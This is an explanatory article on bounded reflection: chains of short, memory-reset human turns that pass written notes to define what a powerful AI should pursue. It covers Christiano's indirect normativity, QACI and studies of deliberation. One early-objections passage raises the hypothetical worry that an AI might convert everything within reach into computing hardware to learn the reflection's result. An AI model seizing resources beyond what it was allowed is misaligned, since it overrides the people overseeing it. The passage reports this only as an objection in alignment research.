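# Bounded human reflection for aligning AI: short turns, resets and written notes passed between reviewers

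## What is bounded reflection, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Bounded reflection is a proposed way of finding out what people would want from a powerful AI if they had thought it through. It replaces one very long deliberation with a chain of short ones. Each reviewer starts with no memory of the earlier work, reads earlier reviewers' notes, thinks for a limited time and writes notes for the next reviewer. The last set of notes contains the answer.

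Bounded reflection is an idea in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse. It descends from proposals of the early 2010s in which an AI's goal depends on the outcome of a long human deliberation that never actually takes place. No full scheme of this kind appears to exist. Work on the subject consists of thought experiments, experiments with people who work in relay, and results about AI systems. Findings from one of these categories don't apply to another without further argument.

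### Goals that nobody can write down

The goal of a chess program is easy to state because the rules of chess define a win, but no such rules exist for a general-purpose AI. The paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* considers a future AI that follows a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every state of affairs. Anyone writing that rule by hand would have to decide in advance how to weigh a year of life against a loss of freedom, whether animals count, what the living owe to people not yet born, and many smaller matters. People disagree about all of these, and the blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) points out that philosophers do not even agree on a method for settling them.

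One remedy is to ask people as questions come up, but people often wouldn't stand by an answer they gave in ten seconds. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes a student looking for a video lecture. Clicks and likes mostly record what viewers thought at a glance. The student would rather have the opinion of someone who had looked up the lecturer's sources, because a lecture can look useful at first and turn out to be full of errors.

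The better answer is called considered judgement, which is what a person would say after enough thought under good conditions. This definition depends heavily on what counts as "enough" and "good", and much of the later argument is about that.

Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by pointing to a process that would determine the goal. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* entry gives the example of pointing to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The programmer has to describe a process whose result she would trust, but she does not have to know what is good.

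### Christiano's 2012 formalisation

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) turned this strategy into a definition. He claimed that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously given a precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause a disaster. He did not claim to have solved the control problem.

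In this construction, H is a mathematical model of one particular person. Researchers would record data about that person, such as brain scans, and define H as the result of a search for a model that explains the data. T is an idealised computer with unlimited memory and running time. The definition places H in a hypothetical environment with access to T, where H works until it produces an output. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the 2012 post that brought the idea to the discussion forum LessWrong, Christiano expected H to begin by making the surroundings pleasant and creating a community of colleagues, perhaps copies of H or simulations of other people. They would then study what ought to be done.

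The output is a single number, and the AI's goal is to maximize it. A single number can still express human values because the people inside could use T to simulate the AI, work out how it behaves, and set the number high if it behaves well and low if it does not. They could also use the number to encourage the AI to replace itself with a different and better kind of agent.

The reflection doesn't actually have to happen. Its definition fixes the number, as a formula would, and the AI only has to form reasonable beliefs about it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which can be defined in one line but which nobody could count. A mathematician can still estimate that number closely, because there are roughly x/ln x primes below x. There is no comparable theorem for what a person would conclude after centuries of thought, so an AI would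 have to rely on what it can learn about people.

An AI may have to act while it is still unsure what verdict reflection would reach. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* works with a simpler version of the goal, in which U(w) is the rating he would give to a possible world w after idealised reflection. He then suggests rating actions instead. U′(a) is the rating he would give to an action a after the same process, and the AI takes the action with the highest expected U′. Suppose an AI is 90% confident that reflection would rate a bold action at 1 and gives a 10% chance to a rating of −100. The expected rating is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so the AI would choose a modest action with a sure rating of 0.5, even without knowing the verdict. This caution depends on the AI's estimates being good. An AI that put the chance of the −100 rating at one in a million would choose the bold action.

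Christiano had another reason for evaluating actions rather than possible worlds. Possible worlds are vast, and a person evaluating them might have to think for so long that they became somebody very different. An action is a smaller and more familiar thing to judge, so evaluating actions is already a step toward shorter reflection. The process that judges an action also needs to be only as wise as the AI, because consequences the AI cannot foresee cannot guide its choice.

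### The early objections

The LessWrong discussion raised most of the difficulties that later schemes have faced. One commenter asked how capable the person had to be. A village fool in the hypothetical environment would presumably fail, so some threshold exists, and nobody had shown that a reasonably intelligent person is above it. In reply, another participant hoped that an AI as intelligent as people could reason about what the process would produce, as people can, perhaps after noticing that it can watch people or ask them. The participant conceded that this assumes the process works, and for the reasons its designers have in mind.

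This reply is more about the AI than the person, and it doesn't change the threshold. Another participant objected that the lone person would have to create the first colleagues, organise them into a productive society and prevent value drift in everyone, themselves included, before the real work could begin. Value drift means a change in what someone cares about that they would not have endorsed beforehand. The commenter thought this was far too hard for one person, and it does look harder than most of the questions the scheme was supposed to answer.

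Another worry was that the AI might have a motive to turn everything within reach into computing hardware. It does not in principle have to run the process, but it might find no other practical way to learn the result. Supporters answered that an estimate is enough. One commented on *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a critical post from the same year, that people can make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow, and that it would be odd if a strong AI could not.

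The best counter to this was a thought experiment showing that a goal can be perfectly well defined and still give an AI no guidance. It replaces the brain scans in the definition of H with their hash, a short digital fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original data. It also adds an instruction to search through all possible data until something matches the hash. The definition still picks out the same person and the same final number. But an AI that cannot break the hash learns nothing about that person from it, and could not even infer from the definition alone that torture would get a low rating.

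Christiano's side replied that the AI could use the models people already have of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that an AI with modest initial computing power could build a usable model of a human from raw scans, and wondered what it could ask when nobody knows how to define "torture" formally. The exchange did not settle the question. Present-day language models learn much about human opinion from text, which makes the first option easier to imagine than it was in 2012, but they do not show that anyone can predict the end point of centuries of reflection.

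*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* rejects the whole approach. It argues that Christiano formalised how to hand the problem safely to simulated researchers but did not address the problem itself. It proposes studying directly how human beings make decisions, working out how those decision procedures would improve themselves by their own standards, and building the result into an AI. A defender replied in the comments that he would gladly switch to the direct approach once somebody had a workable plan for it, but that at the time he saw one only for the indirect problem. This disagreement is about where to spend research effort and does not show that the definition is wrong.

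*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises an objection that bears more closely on bounded reflection. The designers of H have to decide what to include in the model, and each decision is a moral one. They might leave out hunger because it makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, or keep it because the capacity to go hungry is part of what makes people sympathise with others. The essay applies the same point to time, arguing that the question "what is right?" has turned into "how long do we run the simulation?", which hardly anybody has intuitions about. Bounded reflection is still open to this objection, because somebody has to choose the length and number of turns. But the length of a turn is on a scale people know, since most adults have some idea of what they are like after a day's hard thinking and none of what they would be like after five hundred years.

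### Slow judgements

A few years later, Owain Evans and his collaborators put the same aim in a form that machine-learning researchers could work on. They call a judgement slow if it takes a long time because it involves step-by-step reasoning, research, experiments or talks with experts. In his workshop slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans proposes an agent that takes the action a person would approve of most after, say, five days of thought. He writes h(x; t) for a person's judgement about x after time t, and h*(x) for the judgement after long deliberation.

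His running example is a claim by the politician Mitt Romney to have cut the size of his state's government. Alice gives it a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after 320 seconds and 25% after 540 seconds. Her considered answer is 0%. Training an AI on her first reaction would teach it to be undecided about a claim she would reject on reflection.

A single slow judgement can take up to five hours of work, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation that worked with Evans. The team therefore wanted to collect many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and to train a model to predict the slow from the quick. In a pilot, people compared rough numerical estimates or judged political statements. Between the quickest and slowest judgements, accuracy rose from 59% to 79% on the estimates and from 56% to 65% on the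 political statements, where guessing would give about 50%. But on the political statements people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy, so their scores tended to get worse with more time under a rule that penalises misplaced confidence.

The main dataset held about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people, and Evans and colleagues acknowledged that it had serious limitations. Slow judgements beat fast ones by less than they had expected, and they could hardly tell differences between individuals from noise. Even for the "slow" judgements, participants had only a little over four minutes in total for an estimate and eight minutes for a political statement. The project therefore gives some support to the view that a few more minutes improve an answer, but nobody in the study measured the target, the five-day judgement h*.

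### Three limits and a notation

Bounded reflection keeps the same target but limits the thinking used to reach it in three ways. Each reviewer's turn has a fixed length, such as a day. A reset separates the turns, so the next reviewer is either a different person or the same person restored to their starting state, and remembers nothing from earlier turns. Only written notes pass from one turn to the next.

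Very long reflection can lead to fatigue, obsession and value drift. Bounded reflection gives these problems only one short turn to build up in any one reviewer, but it also loses everything the reviewer understood and did not write down.

In symbols, reviewer i reads the question q and the notes n(i), works for time t, and writes the notes n(i+1):

n(i+1) = Rᵢ(q, n(i); t)

Rᵢ stands for whatever reviewer i does with the material. The first notes, n(1), are blank, and after k turns the answer is in n(k+1). The turns take k × t in total, but reviewers spend part of each turn reading old notes and writing new ones. If this overhead takes time o per turn, k × (t − o) is left for fresh thought. In Evans's notation, the hope is that n(k+1) comes close to h*(q) even though no reviewer thought for longer than t.

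Suppose a hospital has more patients than courses of a new treatment and asks whether younger patients should go first. One ethicist might think about this for a week. In a chain, seven reviewers each get one eight-hour day instead. The first, who has no notes to read, lists the main positions, decides that the real dispute is between saving the most years of life and giving everyone an equal chance, and writes two pages. The second spends an hour reading them, then tests the years-of-life view and records a problem case: a disabled patient with a shorter life expectancy would always lose to a healthy one of the same age. The third looks for a rule that avoids this result and fails, but records what she tried so that the fourth doesn't try it again. By the seventh day, the notes contain a recommendation, the reasons for it, and two objections that nobody could answer.

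If reading and writing take two hours of each day, the reviewers spend 42 of their 56 hours on the question itself. The lone ethicist would have lost less time and kept half-formed doubts that she never wrote down, but she would also have kept any attachment she had developed to her idea from Monday. Reviewer four has no such attachment, except for any he picked up from reading the notes.

### Who the reviewers are

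The formula does not specify what Rᵢ is, and what we can learn from a chain depends on that choice. Anyone can run a chain with real people today, but nobody can wipe a person's memory, so each reset requires a new participant. Because the reviewers then differ in skill and values, a change in the answer between the third day and the fourth may reflect progress in the argument or just the fourth reviewer's different views.

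A chain of predicted or simulated people is closer to what Christiano had in mind. The reset can restore the same person every time, so a single R replaces all the Rᵢ. If the model is deterministic and a reviewer passes on exactly the notes she received, every later reviewer will do the same, so the process has ended. That may mean the question is settled, or only that this person can't get any further with those notes and that much time. One proposal of this kind, question-answer counterfactual intervals, would use a chain of one-day turns to define an AI's goal. All such chains are thought experiments, because nobody can yet model a particular person in the detail they require.

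AI stand-ins for the human reviewers, usually language models, take almost no effort to reset. A new session has no access to earlier ones unless somebody supplies the text, so researchers can run hundreds of turns in an afternoon and keep every note. The result is a model's considered conclusion, and researchers need separate evidence that a person would have reached the same one.

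## Why not let one person think for as long as they like?

A chain of reviewers loses whatever they understood but did not write down, and each reviewer spends part of their turn reading and writing notes. One person who kept thinking would avoid both problems. Anyone who proposes a chain therefore needs reasons to believe that long reflection goes wrong, and there is a serious case for long reflection.

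### The case for length

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill favour a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once it is safe from extinction and comparable disasters, works out what is of value before it does anything irreversible with the resources of space. The proposed lengths listed in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry include centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute) and perhaps a million years (MacAskill, in a 2018 interview).

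Such lengths make sense if waiting loses little value and mistakes could lose a lot. In a comment thread, Christiano guessed that each year of delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the total value at stake. At that rate, ten thousand years of thought would lose one part in 100,000 and a million years would lose a tenth of one per cent, whereas choosing the wrong values could lose most of the total. This rough guess counts only the loss from delay, so it would be no guide if waiting brought other dangers.

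The main criticism in the EA Forum entry is that humanity could hardly make itself safe without first making large, irreversible decisions about global governance, human enhancement and space, the same decisions the long reflection is supposed to prepare for. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, also asks whether humanity could sustain such a period and whether it would discover the best future.

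The long reflection is a plan for a civilisation, however, whose members would presumably continue to be born and die. At 25 years per generation, ten thousand years of reflection would span 400 generations, and each would know about earlier ones only from what it read or heard from its elders. That is closer to a chain with very long turns than to one person thinking without a break. Christiano has said that the kinds of moral change people trust most involve many people talking, small adjustments and new generations. So one can support the long reflection without supporting letting one person think indefinitely.

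A more direct argument for letting a person think longer is that nobody has to pick a number of years in advance. In a discussion of how an AI might infer human values, Christiano described his approach as letting deliberation continue until one expects it to have converged adequately. A one-day limit looks crude by comparison. This approach also requires no theory of how the human mind is built, because the AI only has to predict where the person's thinking would settle.

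But people may settle on a view that is false or that they don't want to act on. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, therefore centers on whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, both reach an accurate understanding of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. If a person's opinions stop changing, that doesn't show she has met either requirement, because she may only have become set in her ways.

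In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the theory that usually underlies these proposals, which holds that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. He asks which idealised version that would be. One candidate is ten copies of him who think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years or another layer of checking, and he compares the choice to a game of naming the largest number. Any fixed limit, including a one-day turn, looks arbitrary because a longer process might have caught a mistake.

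Carlsmith does not conclude that longer reflection is better. He thinks that different idealised versions of a person might disagree a great deal but still all reject some of the same things. For example, no version of himself that he finds plausible would devote the world's resources to eating bricks. He also imagines being advised by a ghost of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts the ghost partly because it is so ordinary, and he starts to lose confidence in its values when he lets it copy itself, redesign itself and found a civilisation.

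One could still defend deferring to the longer process as a wager. If all good ways of reflecting reach the same conclusions, a person who sticks to present convictions misses out on them, and if they reach different conclusions, deferring loses nothing. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay rejected the second half of this argument, because somebody who already cares about something definite can lose it by deferring to a process that might reach any conclusion. The wager suits people who are very unsure of their values and gets worse as their convictions get firmer.

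### Five ways it might go wrong

The simplest worry is that people need company and variety to stay sane, that long reflection would deprive them of both, and that a damaged person's verdict would still count. The verdict would count under any scheme that defines an AI's goal as whatever the reflection finally produces. The assumption that the person would lack company and variety is weaker. Christiano's hypothetical person can create companions, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, describes an idealised human in a familiar, supportive virtual environment with other people to talk to. The person could still be harmed before the companions exist, and centuries of reflection might wear people down even in good company.

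The argument from value drift has three premises. People change their minds for good reasons, but also because of moods, vanity and the company they keep. These changes can build on one another, since a person's new values then influence what she reads and whom she believes. And she will not notice the drift, because she has only her present values to judge by. If all three premises are right, a longer reflection can take her further from her original values without her seeing anything wrong.

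An example from Carlsmith complicates this argument. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about it in advance will consider it brainwashing, but after reading it she will think it opened her eyes. The change counts as drift because she would not have endorsed it beforehand. The conversion of a slaveholder who would have refused in advance to let abolitionist pamphlets sway him counts as drift for the same reason. A defender of long reflection can fairly object that this test favours the earlier self. Someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later self has authority, and both selves will favour their own judgment.

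The difficulty grows as the two selves become more different. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is light bouncing between tiny mirrors and is probably not conscious. The alternative is a world of happy puppies. The enlarged self tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or its values have become alien to his own.

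A third danger is that people argue themselves into extreme conclusions. A lone thinker judges her own arguments, and a false step usually looks sound to the person who took it. In ethics, there is no experiment that would expose the mistake. Suppose an argument has twenty independent steps and she has a 95% chance of being right about each. The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. More time helps if she spends it on checking. If she raises her chance of being right about each step to 99.5%, the chance that the whole argument holds rises to about 90%. If she spends the time adding more steps, it falls.

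When someone reflects alone, their satisfaction with the result is poor evidence that they checked it well. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him look back on the process as enlightenment. A reset helps by giving the argument to a reader who did not write it, though a fresh reader can also fall for a persuasive text.

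Another argument is that moral judgement may be unreliable outside the range of cases it was formed on. People form theirs in ordinary life, among perhaps a few hundred acquaintances and over a few decades. Long reflection goes outside that range because the questions become strange and so does the person, who may by then be five hundred years old and answerable to nobody. In the comments on one of Dai's LessWrong posts, Christiano recalled a suggestion that an idealised person might conclude that she was living in a simulation and behave differently as a result. Daily resets would keep the reviewer ordinary but would not make the questions less strange.

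Another participant in that discussion would often trust real people living through a situation over idealised people who reason about it from a safe distance. Christiano replied that an idealised person who believes an experience would improve her views can choose to have it. The participant largely accepted this, but objected that such a person would choose not to undergo waterboarding, even if she could not judge the matter properly without it.

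The last of the five dangers is dependence on order. Suppose a reviewer reads a strong argument that only total happiness matters, and treats it as settled. When she later hears that no number of small pleasures can justify torturing someone, she explains the intuition away. If she had considered the torture case first, she might have kept that intuition and rejected the theory. If early conclusions shape how people weigh later ones, two equally careful people can read the same books in a different order and reach different conclusions. Carlsmith accepts that order might matter even for someone who eventually reads everything.

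Nobody will read every argument. In comments on the EA Forum, Dai describes philosophical debate as a tree of arguments and replies that grows exponentially. With three replies to each argument, the tenth round alone would contain 59,049 arguments. People use intuition to choose which branch to explore, and Dai notes that philosophers who know the same literature still disagree about what follows from it. Resets do not solve this problem, because the notes also influence the order in which reviewers consider arguments. But resets make the effect of that order easier to detect, since researchers can start a second chain from blank notes and see whether it reaches the same answer.

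### Instincts as a safety check

In the LessWrong post that started that discussion, Dai wrote that AI safety researchers should not begin by assuming that humans are safe. He listed moral and philosophical reflection among the safety mechanisms people do have. A commenter, cousin_it, disagreed, arguing that reflection is divergent and unsafe and that low-level instincts keep it in check. He gave the example of a person who concludes from a grand theory of society that a whole class of people must be killed to bring about a golden age, but who has a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong.

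Dai replied that instincts, too, were trained on a very narrow set of data. He asked cousin_it to imagine a computer game that has accidentally evolved seemingly sentient creatures, and to consider whether the player may shut it down. It could matter whether the player saves the game first, whether he ever means to resume it, and whether identical creatures are living in many other copies. Never switching anything off would not be a safe answer, because if there is no moral need to keep the creatures running, doing so may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Dai conceded that reflection goes wrong "pretty often", but he saw no remedy except to learn how to do it better, perhaps with help from AI.

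A third participant tried to answer the questions using a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to the irreversible destruction of unique knowledge and experience. Under that principle, the player may shut the game down if he saves it and might resume it later, and identical copies are expendable if somebody needs the resources. Dai answered with a case of two computers, cut off from each other except that a creature in one can blow up the other for a small reward. The victim's knowledge was never available to the attacker or anybody else, so the principle gives the attacker no reason to hold back. The participant replied that the principle made intuitive sense in various real-life situations and in many less familiar ones, including those Dai had raised, but was not meant to hold in every imaginable case.

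Dai's example works because readers feel that blowing up the other creature is wrong, and he also appealed to what seems intuitively right about conscious experience. He used an instinct to check a theory, in a case far from anything that formed the instinct. Later in the thread he wrote that fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking should serve as safety checks on each other. This position is more plausible than his first reply and closer to cousin_it's. Instinct is good at stopping monstrous plans whose victims look like people, but it helps much less with questions about saved copies.

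If both checks matter, a very long turn is a concern because one of them may stop working. Someone who has defended a theory for three hundred years has had a long time to get used to its ugliest consequences. A fresh reviewer reacts to them with ordinary revulsion, as long as the notes state them plainly. That may be the best argument for resets, but nobody appears to have measured how quickly moral revulsion wears off when people do nothing but reason.

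### Does deliberation need competition?

All five dangers arise within the deliberation. Dai has also suggested that people think well only under outside pressure. He was responding to an essay in which Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition. Christiano argued that if two people, Alice and Bob, have to compete for wealth and power while they work out what they want, the competition will change them. He hoped that they could one day leave the competing to trustworthy AI systems and take their time deliberating.

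In reply, Dai asked whether human deliberation had progressed this far only because of competition. He wrote that today's standards of argument came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies conquered others, or adopted the standards to avoid conquest or to keep up economically. Without such pressure, he suggested, these standards might decay. Beliefs work partly as signals, like clothes, and may drift as fashion does, and new technology such as social media can unintentionally disrupt good habits. He added that much of what people say and think serves to win status and allies, and that it is hard to predict how they would reason once AI systems did their competing for them.

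Christiano agreed that competition is an important sanity check and that losing it would be scary. But he thought careful people could build a similar check into their own deliberation by looking out for choices that would make them lose in open competition, then asking whether they endorsed those choices anyway. He saw little empirical support for permanent backsliding. Dai said he wasn't claiming direct evidence of that, which would be hard to get for the far future, but that he saw severe backsliding in the present on both sides of American politics.

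Dai and Christiano gave very different estimates of how much of the future's potential value people will lose through bad deliberation. Dai said "easily" more than half. Christiano guessed 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about most of the second.

Much depends on whether people recover from bad ideas. Suppose that each year a community of thinkers has a one in a thousand chance of adopting an idea that stops all further progress. If it never recovers, its chance of still making progress after a thousand years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and that chance keeps falling. If it takes a hundred years on average to recover, its chance of making progress at any given time levels off at about 91%. Both rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example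 shows why Christiano's greatest concern within the first 10% was the power to lock in a view, since that would reduce the recovery rate to zero.

In more recent comments, Dai still doubts MacAskill's hopes for a society that reflects well. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, he writes, and most of them seem to lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values in a positive way. He wants a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy correctly, that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. If he is right, shorter turns won't fix the problem either, because reviewers still won't be able to recognise the better argument.

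### Evidence from isolation and group discussion

Some of these premises concern how people behave, and researchers have tested a few of them over hours, days and months.

*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) followed six healthy men sealed for 520 days in a chamber of 550 cubic metres. The men filled in weekly questionnaires on mood, depression and conflict, and wore wrist devices that recorded sleep and activity. One reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, reaching a mild-to-moderate level in more than a tenth of them. Another developed lasting insomnia and often performed poorly on tests of alertness. Two showed no disturbance and reported no distress throughout.

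Those men had company, but some of the 247 male prisoners in *A Longitudinal Study of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2013) were in solitary confinement. The others were in the general prison population. The men completed a standard questionnaire about their symptoms every three months for a year. Every group improved slightly, and the segregated men showed no sign of the faster decline the researchers had expected. This is weak evidence that solitude is harmless, because prisoners may under-report symptoms and the comparison group was also living in harsh conditions. It does count against the idea that everyone left alone for a year breaks down.

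For a scheme that relies on one person, how much individuals differed in the Mars simulation is more worrying than the average. A crew can compensate for a member who is unwell, but Christiano's definition starts with only H. If H turns out to resemble the man who had bad weeks 93% of the time, H's judgement still decides everything.

The best-known danger of thinking in groups is group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk to one another. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) put 63 Colorado citizens into ten small groups, five from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and five from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. People gave their opinions anonymously on climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, discussed each subject for about fifteen minutes, tried to reach a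 group verdict and then gave their anonymous opinions again. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within the groups became more alike, and the gap between the cities widened.

Deliberative polls have had different results. In these polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of citizens receives balanced briefing material, talks in small mixed groups with a moderator and questions experts. At America in One Room, held in Texas in 2019, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend on five national issues, while a control group answered the same surveys without attending. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, reported that supporters of the two parties moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and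 felt less hostile to each other. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to 40%.

The researchers surveyed both groups again about a year later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues reported that attendees still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and whether they voted, and attributed these differences to greater political engagement. A few days of discussion can therefore affect people a year later. However, greater engagement is not the same as better judgement, and we would also expect a lasting change if the event had misled people.

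The Colorado and Texas groups differed in membership, materials, moderation and time, so comparing them cannot show which difference caused the different results. The comparison does suggest that discussion doesn't always move opinions in the same direction. This matters for a hypothetical thinker who fills her world with copies of herself, because no group could be more like-minded. Colleagues who disagree with her from the start would be a better safeguard than a larger number who agree with her.

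Discussion also doesn't reliably bring people to agreement. In *Dissensus on Consensus* (Cato Unbound, 2009), Fishkin wrote that the variance of opinion in his results sometimes fell after deliberation and sometimes rose, though he believed that people at least understood the reasons on each side. Anyone who expects long reflection to converge has to assume that centuries of it would produce the agreement that a weekend of discussion does not reliably produce.

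### From a weekend to a thousand years

That supposition might be true. A thousand years is about 700 times as long as the Mars simulation, and ten thousand years is roughly 900,000 times as long as a four-day meeting. Over such periods a small effect may compound, level off or reverse, and we can't tell which from short studies. The Colorado groups moved apart in an afternoon, but we can't calculate a rate of drift per century from that. Perhaps most of the movement came in the first ten minutes, or perhaps someone in Boulder would have started to argue the other side if the discussions had lasted another month.

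Short experiments are more useful for refuting sweeping claims. The two untroubled crew members show that 17 months of confinement does not disturb everybody, and the Colorado groups show that talking things over does not always moderate people. History covers longer periods, and Dai and Christiano looked there for evidence about backsliding, but it records societies whose members kept dying and being replaced. Nobody has watched one mind work on a question for two hundred years, so the evidence does not establish whether such a mind would go mad, drift or find the truth.

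Bounded reflection has an advantage even if long reflection isn't bad, because designers can run trials of a one-day turn. The advantage applies only to a single turn, though. A chain of 365,000 one-day turns would also last a thousand years, and although no reviewer would grow old, the notes would be handed down over that whole period.

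## How would a chain of one-day reviewers define an AI's goal?

For a chain of one-day turns to guide an AI, someone must write a goal that refers to what the chain would conclude. The most fully specified attempt is question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), which Tamsin Leake developed at Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation. Like Christiano's 2012 construction, QACI refers to a deliberation that never takes place. It starts from an ordinary day in a real person's life rather than from the brain scans and idealised environment Christiano used, and every turn of the chain is a different version of that day.

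Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* presents the reasoning as a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series. Leake and Persson set out the full mathematics in a companion post, *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Both posts are thought experiments, though much of their content is in equations.

### One real day

The scheme starts with an exchange that would actually take place between a computer and its user. The computer generates a large random file, which Leake calls the question, and shows it to the user. She has a day with it and sends back a file of her own, the answer, in the evening. The computer is programmed to do nothing until it receives the answer, and then to start the AI.

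On the real day, the file contains only random noise, so the user has no question to answer. The AI's goal depends on what she would have sent back if the file had contained something else. Suppose it had read "what should the utility function be?", followed by enough spaces to fill it. She would have seen at once that it wasn't random, spent the day on the question and returned her best attempt. The name refers to this counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in different circumstances, and to the interval between question and answer.

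Leake has compared the arrangement to sending messages to your past self at one fixed moment. Someone living before the industrial revolution could have understood the idea, because the deliberation doesn't involve any AI. The AI has to estimate how the deliberation would turn out.

### How one day becomes many

One day is too short to work out what a powerful AI should do, so the first version of the proposal copies the user's hypothetical answer, word for word, into the file of another hypothetical day. Each user improves on the text she finds, until one of them begins her answer with a fixed phrase (in the dialogue, Leake suggests "okay, i'm done for sure:"). She then writes the AI's goal in formal mathematics, so the AI never has to interpret English to find it.

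Later versions let the user control the chain herself. Her answer is a mathematical expression, which may contain a request for another day with her notes as the new file. Write H(n) for what she would return after a day with file n, and V(n) for the goal that finally results:

V(n) = u, if H(n) is a finished goal u

V(n) = V(n′), if H(n) is a request for another day with file n′

The AI's goal is V(n₁), where n₁ is the opening question. H replaces R in the general formula for a chain, and t is one day. A chain of 10,000 turns would contain about 27 years of work.

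The chain has a fixed turn length but no preset number of turns, which partly answers Carlsmith's complaint that any limit on reflection looks arbitrary. But a single overconfident user can end the chain too early, and if every user asks for another day, V is undefined and the AI has no goal.

The finished goal u was originally a utility function over possible worlds. Leake and Persson changed it to a function that scores each action available to the AI between 0 and 1, much as Christiano had moved from rating worlds to rating actions.

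### Cindy's first three days

Leake illustrated the scheme with a story about a user called Cindy, which *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* still recommends as an introduction, though it warns that the story is not entirely up to date. Cindy knows how the scheme works. A program uses her webcam, and perhaps other sources, to produce a gigabyte of random data. A second program then starts an AI whose goal is whatever would have resulted from asking her what the utility function should be.

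On the first hypothetical day, Cindy remembers her life up to that morning, including the plan. She opens the file and finds the opening question instead of noise, so she can infer that the day is hypothetical. By evening she hasn't solved the problem, so she returns a request for another day, along with a file. In it she notes that this is only the first iteration and lists her first guesses about what would bring about a utopia.

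The second Cindy sits down on the same morning with the same memories as the first. She can't remember writing the guesses, so she has to work out from the text what the first Cindy meant. She makes a little progress and records it in a new file, noting at the top that it comes from the second iteration. She can copy the original guesses into this file, rewrite them or leave them out.

The third Cindy gets the second Cindy's file. If the second Cindy dropped a guess because it looked silly, the third won't know about it, though she may well think of it again, since she has the same mind. The third Cindy can declare the work finished or ask for a fourth day or something more elaborate, such as several chains at once.

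Cindy has more room for notes than she can use. A gigabyte holds about a billion characters of plain text. At 250 words a minute for eight hours, she can read about 720,000 characters, less than 0.1% of a full file. Each user therefore has to decide what the next one should read first.

Extra days help Cindy only if they make her better at recognising a good answer, because the chain stops at the first answer that claims to be final. One reader questioned the story's assumption that someone with unlimited time and a daily memory wipe would eventually solve the alignment problem. Another replied that with unlimited time even monkeys at typewriters would produce something decent, provided that a human-level intelligence can solve the problem at all. But random typing would produce a great many wrong answers that claim to be final before it produced a right one.

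Cindy will almost certainly realise from the file that she is hypothetical, so the worry about people who conclude that they are in a simulation applies here too. Leake thinks some people understand the situation well enough to act sensibly anyway, and claims to be one of them. Nobody can test that claim by putting someone in the situation, but researchers could see how people behave when asked to act as if they were in it.

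### The formalisation

To turn the story into mathematics, Leake needed a way to find the file in a model of the world, replace it and read off the new answer.

Let w be a complete description of the world at one moment. In the dialogue's simplest illustration, the universe is a Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and w is the list of cells that are on. A program f splits w into the question file q and everything else, r:

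f(w) = (q, r)

A second program g puts the world back together with a different file q′ of the same length:

g(q′, r) = w′

Leake and Persson require that, for every possible q′, f finds q′ when applied to the new world w′. This rules out a program that returns a memorised copy of the original file whatever the world is like.

The answer is then sought in the future that follows from w′ under the laws of physics. To be identifiable there, it must carry a signature, a long code computed from the text of the answer and the question it responds to. If that future contains a file with a valid signature, H(q′) is the file's text.

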